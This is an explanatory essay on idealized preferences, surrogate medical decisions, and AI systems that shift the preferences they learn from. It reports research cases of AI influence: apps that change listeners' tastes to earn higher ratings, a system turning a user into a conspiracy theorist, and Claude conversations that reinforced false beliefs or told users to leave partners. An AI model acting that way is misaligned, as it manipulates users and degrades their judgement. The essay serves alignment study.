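To find out which ice cream someone likes best, Sobel says, a careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time and vary the order. A philosopher can imagine testing lives the same way, by starting the young man again from the same point and changing what he learns first. If he ends up with the same preference every time, the order does not matter. If he doesn't, the philosopher must either explain why one order is the right one or accept that neither life is better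 for him.

As Fumagalli explains, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a cautious rule for a similar problem, in which people's choices vary with features of the situation that should not matter. Under this rule, one option is unambiguously better than another only if people never choose the other when the first is available. If their choices vary and no clear mistake explains why, the rule leaves open which option is better. Applied to idealized reflection, the rule would count an option as better for someone only if they would never choose the alternative, whatever order they learned things in. This test is very strict, because ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders, and one strange result among them would leave the question open.

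### An adviser who is too different

A person who knew everything relevant might hardly resemble the person they were advising. Don Loeb objected in 1995 that it would then be hard to see why the adviser's wishes mattered. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith imagined being advised by a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This adviser wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which are not conscious and whose appeal it cannot explain to him. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, and he cannot tell whether the adviser has discovered something precious or lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about.

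Railton's version helps a little, because the adviser does not have to want the same things for both selves. But the adviser might not care much about the actual self, and might even think an ordinary human life barely worth living, as some people think about life after severe brain damage. Stipulating that the adviser wants whatever is good for the actual self would avoid this problem, but the theory would then rely on the idea it was supposed to explain.

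The objection is much weaker when the adviser knows only a little more than the person. A patient can easily imagine a version of themselves who has read the trial results and lived with a stoma for a year, and can see why that version's opinion would matter.

### Enoch's objection

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what reason these philosophers have to correct people's desires at all. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the watch might otherwise show the wrong time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Likewise, if something is good for a person because they desire it, it is unclear how their desires could need correcting.

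Defenders could reply that idealized preferences give more plausible results. Enoch thinks this reply is ad hoc, since the theory itself gives no reason to idealize. Defenders could also point out that people already try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch answers that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that some things are worth wanting whether or not they want them. He concedes that his objection does not defeat philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value, and Sobel notes that many defenders of idealization do propose this.

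Sobel's own reply is that people can be right or wrong about what an option would be like. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. Correcting her picture of the marriage therefore helps to find out whether she really wants to marry him. The ice cream test works the same way, since the tester does not have to assume that any flavour is the right one to like.

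Enoch also thinks these theories appeal to people because a person's good should not be alien to them, and this idea seems to favour their actual desires. Sobel answers that visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and nobody finds the advice alienating just because it leads them to a restaurant they hadn't wanted to visit. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

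Sobel's reply seems to justify giving people accurate information about their options, but it does not justify everything that philosophers include in idealization, such as being calm or getting rid of desires one dislikes. A frightened patient may know exactly what a stoma would be like. If the preference they would have when calm should count for more, the reason cannot be that their frightened preference is based on false beliefs. Dorsey similarly argues, in a talk on these theories, that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealization can differ.

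### A less demanding standard

Fumagalli agrees that requiring complete information and unlimited reasoning ability is untenable, and he defends a more modest theory. In his view, people are well off to the extent that they satisfy preferences based on accurate information and considered judgement. These preferences can be somewhat incomplete or inconsistent, and how much people need to know depends on the person and the choice. The theory therefore doesn't require someone who can compare every life, and the informed self can still be much like the actual one.

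Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden object that there is no reason to think people have an inner rational self with consistent preferences. Fumagalli replies that the theory does not need one. Even when people's answers vary with the wording, researchers can often narrow their preference to a range. Suppose a patient would accept at most 8 percentage points of extra recurrence risk to avoid a stoma when a doctor describes the choice one way, and at most 14 when the doctor describes it another way. The patient would accept 5 points and refuse 20 under either description. Their preference is unclear only between 8 and 14 points.

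Consistency is harder to restore. Suppose someone would rather live in Leeds than Bristol, in Bristol than Cardiff, and in Cardiff than Leeds. They might pay a little for each move they prefer and end up back where they started with less money. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people were willing to revise choices like these once they noticed the problem. But there are three ways to do it:

- Reverse the preference for Cardiff over Leeds, which gives Leeds, Bristol, Cardiff.
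- Reverse the preference for Leeds over Bristol, which gives Bristol, Cardiff, Leeds.
- Reverse the preference for Bristol over Cardiff, which gives Cardiff, Leeds, Bristol.

Each city comes first in one ranking. Consistency requires the person to give something up, but it does not help them decide what.

An assessor can use informed preferences without accepting Fumagalli's whole theory. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, who deny that satisfying a preference is what makes someone better off, still think people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them when they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. On either view, an assessor has reason to help a patient correct a false belief before relying on their choice.

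### What better information leaves unsettled

Better information can correct a patient's beliefs about leaks, remind them how much of their day would have nothing to do with the stoma, and help them predict how far they would adapt. However, some choices would remain difficult even if their predictions were perfect.

A person deciding whether to emigrate could know exactly how they would value each life and still have to decide how much weight to give their present preferences. An informed adviser would face the same question. Full information may not settle whether to discount an adapted preference either, since a person can know exactly how oppression shaped their wishes and still endorse them.

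Becoming informed can also create the preference it is meant to reveal. Carlsmith discusses a machine that gives people intense bliss. Most people who try it come to think time in the machine is the best thing in life. Someone who now cares more about friends and work learns that they would come to think so too if they tried it. If they must try the machine to be fully informed, their idealized preference will favor the machine. If they need not try it, they will choose without knowing what it is like. They already know how their preferences would change, so they cannot learn from more facts whether the change would be an insight or something like an addiction.

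One possible test of an influence is whether the same process would have persuaded the person of anything at all. Brainwashing fails this test because it could have instilled the opposite belief. But children also become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few people think this makes the attachment suspect. A process that passes the test can still mislead people because of its particular content. The test is a useful warning sign, but it cannot separate good influences from bad ones.

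### When analysing reasons makes a choice worse

Real people cannot become fully informed, but they can think harder. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* quotes Benjamin Franklin's advice to list the reasons for and against a choice in two columns over three or four days. Psychologists have found that analysing one's reasons can make a choice worse. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students compared brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed why they liked or disliked each one agreed less with experts than the other students did. Their disagreement does not show that they chose badly, since a student can reasonably enjoy a jam that experts dislike.

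Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used the students' own later satisfaction instead. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women, chosen at random, wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

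Of the women who had not analysed their reasons, 95 per cent chose a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. An average of 25 days later, the researchers telephoned the women and reached 40 of the 43. They asked whether each woman still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much money she would want for it. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied overall than those who had not (p = 0.02), although both groups had liked their chosen posters equally at the start.

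Wilson and colleagues think people often cannot tell why they like something, so they give whatever reasons are easiest to put into words. The women wrote down about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings then closely followed those reasons. At home, they probably stopped thinking about the reasons and went back to their usual tastes.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The test included only six women who had analysed their reasons, chosen a humorous poster and then answered the telephone. Women who had analysed their reasons but still chosen a painting were also somewhat less satisfied than women who had chosen a painting without analysing their reasons. Choosing the wrong kind of poster cannot explain that difference, though it may be due to chance.

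Analysing reasons seemed to do less harm to women who had taken more art courses, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also expected little harm when the real reasons are easy to state, as with a can opener. They noted that concentrating on one's feelings without trying to explain them does not seem to have the same effect as analysing reasons.

The poster experiment had only 43 participants and seems to have no published direct replication, so its result remains tentative. The experiments in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* tested a different claim, that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them and leave them to unconscious thought, and found no such benefit. According to Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of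 the evidence for unconscious decision-making has failed to replicate. These failures are a good reason not to tell patients to stop thinking and trust their instincts, but they do not refute the poster study, whose control group did not use a special period of unconscious thought.

The poster study suggests that thinking more about a choice can move it further from what someone will later want. It does not refute theories of idealized preference, because a few minutes spent listing reasons is nothing like ideal reflection. An assessor could ask a patient which treatment they favour before asking for reasons. If listing reasons then changes the patient's mind, the assessor should check that the new preference is settled before relying on it.

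### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which would make idealized preferences the goal of a very powerful AI system. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes they would share.

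In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that obeyed him would give him the wrong box, whereas one that worked out what he would want if he knew the facts would give him box B. Yudkowsky also hoped to prevent programmers from permanently building their own moral mistakes into the system.

Yudkowsky recognized that most predictions would be much harder than the one about Box B. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the actual person, "spread" for how unpredictable the result would be, and "muddle" for conflict among a person's own wishes. The Box B case has almost none of these problems. The galaxy-sized adviser's patterns of light are an extreme case of distance, and an outcome that depends on which book someone reads first has a large spread.

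Acting only on shared wishes makes the proposal more cautious, but people might come to agree because the process had changed them all in the same way. The instruction to make people more like the people they wish they were can also conflict with itself. Someone may wish they were more ambitious and also wish they were more content with what they have. The AI would need a way to choose between those wishes before it could work out what this person would want. (An AI system trained on people's actual choices would not avoid the problem, because the same conflict may have shaped those choices.)

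### Idealized selves who disagree

Carlsmith had found theories of idealized preference plausible, but argued that they cannot provide the single standard some people want from them. He contrasted people with an imaginary robot whose only goal, written into its program, is to make paperclips. With more information, the robot could learn better ways to make paperclips without changing its goal. A person has no such goal, only desires, habits and principles that may conflict. Idealization has to turn these into a consistent set of values, with no original goal to check the result against.

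The result therefore depends on how the person reflects, and Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure for reflection. The first is to use a procedure that suits everyone, such as giving each person all the facts, but facts alone do not determine how much someone should trust a strong intuition that conflicts with an attractive principle. The second is to let people use the procedure they now favour, but they may be undecided or mistaken about that too. The third is to use the procedure they would favour after ideal reflection, but we would need to know what ideal reflection is before we could find out which procedure they would favour. A brainwashed person might also approve of the procedure that changed them, so approval afterwards does not show that a procedure was good.

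More reflection does not clearly solve the problem. Suppose ten copies of a person think about a question for a thousand years. We could always ask for a hundred copies, a million years, or another group to check the first group's work. In practice people have to stop somewhere, but a theory on which the final answer determines what is good for someone needs a reason to stop at one point rather than another.

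Carlsmith allows that a person's idealized selves might all reach the same conclusion. Even if they didn't, they would probably agree about a lot. So a patient could rule out a treatment that every plausible idealized self would reject, without deciding which self is the best judge.

When a person's idealized selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks there may be no further fact about which one has authority. The person can treat them as advisers but must choose which to listen to, and that choice helps determine what kind of person they become. He also thinks people could reject their idealized selves even if all of those selves agreed. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend would not have to accept that self's values.

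If people are free to reject any conclusion that ideal reflection would lead them to, it is harder to explain how they can be wrong about their own values. Carlsmith admits he has no complete explanation. He can still say that the man who chose box A made a mistake, because the man wanted the diamond all along.

How much to risk on further reflection also depends on how settled a person's values already are. Someone with no firm view about what matters may gain a lot from a process that could change their mind. But a woman devoted to her family could lose something she cares about if the process left her indifferent to them, even if she would be glad of the change afterwards.

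## Designing rules and AI systems that defer to people's choices

If a hospital stopped following patients' choices because patients are bad at predicting what they will want, someone else would have to choose, and that person would make mistakes too. Anyone designing a rule or AI system that defers to people's choices therefore has to compare their errors with those of whoever would choose for them. Some of the best evidence comes from patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen.

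### How well surrogates predict a patient's choice

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarize their 2006 review of 16 studies in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in hypothetical scenarios, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates guessed correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors did worse. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of scenarios involving dementia, reports a similar median accuracy of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent.

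The evidence is mixed on whether it helps families to talk about these choices in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues found that such discussions did not make surrogates more accurate. The dementia review includes two small studies in which they did, one of them after surrogates had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that these discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. A conversation could therefore make a family more confident without making them more accurate.

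A high percentage can also hide a lack of insight. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of people considered what they would want after a stroke, and surrogates matched the patient's answer 76.5 per cent of the time. One scenario offered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates were right in 96 per cent of cases, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right in 97.5 per cent. Since 97.5 per cent of surrogates also said yes, chance alone would produce this much agreement:

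0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.951

The agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, is:

(0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

For a question about joining one kind of clinical trial, the figure was −0.02.

Patients' inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can predict their choices. If a patient gives their usual answer only 80 per cent of the time, even a surrogate who knows them perfectly will match them only 80 per cent of the time. If slips this frequent explain why end-of-life preferences seem unstable, surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy should be judged against a limit of about 80 per cent.

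Surrogates also bring in their own views. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

### What statistical predictors add

If relatives do little better than a guess based on what most people want, a simple rule might replace them. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than most. Many also gave no numerical chance of recovery, so the researchers had to decide whether wording such as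 "unlikely" counted as a good or a bad prognosis.

Newer predictors use information about the individual. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes Annette Rid and David Wendler's 2014 proposal to survey many people and link their treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working version to use machine learning, based on 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time. How impressive that is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation.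 If 65 per cent did, always guessing "yes" would be right nearly as often.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes a more ambitious tool, a language model trained on a patient's own emails, posts and other digital records. It is meant for cases like that of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who has left no directive and whose husband and parents disagree about what she would want. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the records show what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them directly, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. The model might still help, because thousands of messages could each contain a weak hint that no reader would notice. But a family would need evidence that the model can find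 such hints, which a fluent answer in the patient's own style doesn't provide.

Families care about how a preference predictor is used as well as how accurate it is. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but surrogates wanted to decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided based on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

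Even a perfect predictor of choices would copy the patient's forecasting errors, such as wrongly expecting to be miserable with dementia.

### Why error alone does not justify overriding a choice

Suppose a competent patient picks the better of two treatments 80 per cent of the time, and their doctor would pick it 70 per cent of the time. (Both figures are invented, and the errors are independent.) When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

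patient right, doctor wrong = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

doctor right, patient wrong = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The patient is right in 0.24 / 0.38, or 63 per cent, of the disagreements. A rule that the doctor always decides would lower the share of good decisions from 80 to 70 per cent, even though the patient is wrong one time in five. Evidence that patients make mistakes is therefore not enough to justify the rule. The doctor would also have to be more accurate than the patient, or be able to tell which disagreements the patient is wrong about.

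A doctor can sometimes tell that a patient is refusing treatment because of a false belief, such as that a stoma would prevent them from ever swimming again. The doctor can then correct the belief and ask again, which usually fixes the error without taking the decision away from the patient. Overriding the patient would make a difference only if they still refused after learning the facts, and by then the doctor would have much less reason to think they were mistaken.

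*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that many medical decisions have no single best answer, because they depend on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. A doctor who weighs them differently has not shown that the patient is mistaken. People's right to decide about their own bodies is a separate reason to defer to their choices.

This doesn't rule out every override. A delirious patient may predict their later preferences with accuracy close to chance, and some mistakes are so harmful that preventing a few of them is worth causing a larger number of minor ones. But whoever proposes an override has to show that the substitute does better than the person's own choice in cases of that kind.

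### When to ask, and which answer to follow

Even when a rule leaves a choice to the person affected, its designers have to decide when to ask. People who answer early have time to think, and may still have abilities they will later lose, but they know least about the outcome. People who answer late know more, but may be in pain or already attached to what they have. A hospital could ask early and treat the answer as provisional, but asking again takes staff time and makes the patient think about a frightening choice twice.

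Asking again can correct a slip, but an unfair procedure can make slips worse. Suppose a patient prefers watch-and-wait but has a 20 per cent chance of saying "surgery" on any occasion. If a surgeon who favours surgery asks up to three times and stops at the first "yes", the chance of surgery is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

If the hospital always asks three times and follows the majority, the chance is about 0.10. This assumes the answers are independent, and repetition helps less if the patient remembers their last answer. A fair rule sets the number of times to ask in advance and keeps to it whatever the first answer is. It should also let the hospital ask again when the facts change.

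Keeping an option open protects people from mistakes, although they tend to be less satisfied with choices they can still reverse. How long it should stay open depends on how much harm a delay would do. Waiting a month before sterilization does most people little harm, and a mistake could last for life, but waiting a month before cancer surgery may be dangerous. A deadline helps in either case, because without one a person may never decide and so end up with whatever happens by default.

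Sometimes the earlier and later answers conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. If the assistant always followed the earlier answer, it would hold her to the restriction even if her doctor had since relaxed her diet, but always following the later one would make her original instruction useless, because she gave it to guard against moments like this.

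When Alice gives the instruction, she could also say what would count as a real change of mind. For example, she could ask the assistant to lift the ban only if she repeats the request the next morning. She could then still reverse the ban, but not just because she was hungry when she first asked. The drawback is that she would miss one meal that she may have had a good reason to want. People can put similar conditions in an advance directive while they are competent, but a repeated request is not a reliable test once they no longer understand the question.

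Someone also has to decide who may influence the chooser in the meantime. Excluding everyone with a stake in the decision would exclude the people who know the chooser best. A woman whose brother needs a kidney, for example, may want to talk to him before deciding whether to donate one. A hospital can let them talk and still have someone with no stake in the transplant ask for her answer in private. This independent check is much harder to arrange when the same system informs the chooser, records the answer and benefits from it, as many AI systems do.

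### AI systems that change the tastes they learn from

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings or choices as if each person's preferences were fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead use a model in which preferences can change and the system's actions can influence them. At each step the person is in a "cognitive state", which includes their tastes, beliefs and emotions. A reward function gives the value of what happens as judged from that state. The system's actions can change both the world and the person's state, so the value of an event can depend on which state the designer uses to judge it.

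Suppose a music app can follow one of two policies for ten days. Policy A leaves the listener's tastes alone and plays songs worth 6 a day to them. Policy B immediately changes their tastes, then plays songs worth 9 a day by the new tastes but 2 a day by the old ones.

| Tastes used to judge | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Current tastes at each moment | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 |
| Initial tastes | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

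An app that maximizes the ratings the listener actually gives will choose B, and one that maximizes value by the listener's original tastes will choose A. Neither app has predicted wrongly. Pettigrew proposes giving weights to a person's different selves. If the initial tastes get a weight of w and the new ones get 1 − w, B is worth 90 − 70w. B is then better than A when w is below about 0.43, but the ratings don't determine what w should be.

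The same figures can also describe very different changes. B might be an app that teaches someone to love opera, or one that gets them hooked on songs full of hatred. Most people would welcome the first change and object to the second. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob does not want this beforehand but would be pleased with it afterwards. The influence can seem desirable if the same mathematics is used to describe a different situation.

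Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a designer might use, and find a flaw in each. The middle column of this table applies them to the music app, assuming that the listener's tastes would not have changed without it:

| What the system maximizes | Choice in the example | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Value by current tastes at each moment | B | Rewards making people easier to please |
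| Value by final tastes | B | Ignores what the person wanted before the change |
| Value by initial tastes | A | Can lock in tastes the person would have outgrown |
| Value by the tastes the person would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping them develop better tastes than those |
| Value by current tastes, with no influence on tastes allowed | A | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
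| Value by current tastes, one step ahead | Depends on whether tastes change before the first rating | Misses delayed harm |
| Value by the tastes the designer thinks correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to justify that choice |
| Only policies that every possible set of tastes rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Not B, and perhaps not A | Often leaves only doing nothing |

Existing practice resembles several of these standards. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to using current tastes at each moment. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers is more like using final tastes, because people judge each answer after they may have been flattered or misled by it.

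A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial tastes can still harm them, though it looks safer because it seems to have no reason to change those tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximized value according to his initial tastes would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it while he was miserable. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, a system using the same standard would keep him one. Retraining it later might not help, because by then Bob would ask for more of the same.

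Designers can also limit how far ahead a system plans. Suppose policy B needs three days to change the listener's tastes, so that those days are worth only 2 each. Over H days, for H of at least 3, its value by current tastes is:

3 × 2 + 9 × (H − 3) = 9H − 21

Policy A is worth 6H, so B is better only when H is more than 7. An app that planned five days ahead would therefore leave the listener's tastes alone, while one that planned ten days ahead would change them. But planning only a short way ahead can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets an immediate click but gradually destroys people's trust, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

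The last standard in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. If several policies pass, the designer must pick one that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if it is at least as good by every set of tastes and better by at least one. Suppose doing nothing is worth 5 a day by both the listener's old and new tastes. B fails because it is worth only 2 by the old tastes. If A's songs would be worth only 4 a day by the new tastes, A fails too, even though the listener will never acquire those tastes under A. The app should then do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that their standard may often forbid any action, and suggest that this could be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

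Their model also assumes that the designer knows how every action would change a person's preferences, which nobody knows. But better information would not remove the conflict, as the music app example shows. They leave open the possibility that AI systems can help people whose preferences change, since people help one another acceptably without an agreed theory. Keswani and colleagues studied answers about kidney patients that were unstable even without any influence from an AI system, which raises the same question of which answer a system should follow.

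### Proposals to limit AI influence on preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want, and that designers should govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

- **Coherence:** the system must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
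- **Later endorsement:** the person, judging by their preferences at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Limited influence:** the system may change preferences only by a fixed amount in total, and only so fast, compared with some baseline.
- **Factual accuracy:** the system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want.
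- **Open options:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve their ability to choose later.

The constraint on factual accuracy is the easiest to defend, because it does not require anyone to say which values are better. Checking whether people later endorse a change protects them much less. The listener under policy B would endorse the change, because the app gave them tastes that lead them to approve of it.

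Limited influence could stop policy B, but only once someone decides how to measure a change in taste and how much is too much. A limit on size alone would also treat recovering from an addiction and acquiring one as equally large changes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, and suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They present the constraints as a sketch and have not tested them. The sketch usefully separates what the system does from how its makers present it, such as through an app's layout, so a company that blamed its algorithm for changing users' tastes would still have to answer for the layout.

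Preventing change can also do harm. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it a little at every step:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × user's present values

If λ is 0.1 and a user's values suddenly change, the old values still make up nearly half of the assistant's estimate after seven steps (0.9⁷ = 0.48), and the assistant keeps pulling the user back towards that outdated estimate. In the model, people also use an assistant more when it matches their values, so the user's values and the assistant's estimate can stay close while the world changes. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They find that when the strength of the pull is fixed, people can get stuck with values that no longer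 suit their circumstances, and that a more adaptive design reduces the risk.

That result depends on the assumption that each social environment has a best set of values, so failing to keep up with it always counts as a loss. Someone who refuses to adopt a cruel new norm would therefore do badly in the simulation. Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can be a moral duty, and they do not claim that their measure captures everything of value. The simulation also uses no data from real users, so it can show how lock-in might happen but not how likely it is.

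### Immediate ratings and later regret

Training an AI on people's ratings of conversations is more worrying if those ratings differ from what people think later. The best field evidence on this is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. They looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" and told the user to leave. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word.

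Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. They were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often saying they regretted it, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

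The finding that ratings were low after regret is partly true by definition, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier used. The high ratings from users with false beliefs are more informative. Someone who wrongly believes that their colleagues are spying on them, and thanks Claude for confirming it, will give a thumbs up because they have not noticed the error. A developer who trained only on ratings would not learn about the error from such a user.

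No one in the study rated the same conversation again weeks later, so it cannot show how often people change their minds. It could detect regret only when users expressed it within the same conversation, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Clear cases of harm were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.048 per cent showed signs that the user had adopted false beliefs, and 0.018 per cent showed signs of actions that went against the user's values. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one harm.

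Instead of training on raw ratings, developers can use a preference model, a system that scores answers during training. Sharma and colleagues also tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. This did not greatly change the share of answers that took judgement away from the user. So the model did not favour such answers, as users appeared to, but it did little to discourage them.

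*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding aim. It describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. It tells Claude to consider users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes, and to ask whether they would endorse relying on Claude if they thought about it. This appeals to idealized preference, though far more modestly than coherent extrapolated volition does. To follow this guidance, Claude has to predict what a user would endorse, often from a single conversation.

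A developer could check those predictions by asking users a month later whether they were glad they had followed the advice. The answers would reveal some of the regret that an immediate rating misses. They would be less useful where the advice had changed what the user wanted. For example, someone might leave a partner on Claude's recommendation and later come to see the relationship as Claude described it. For such users, the developer would also need a record of what they wanted before the conversation.
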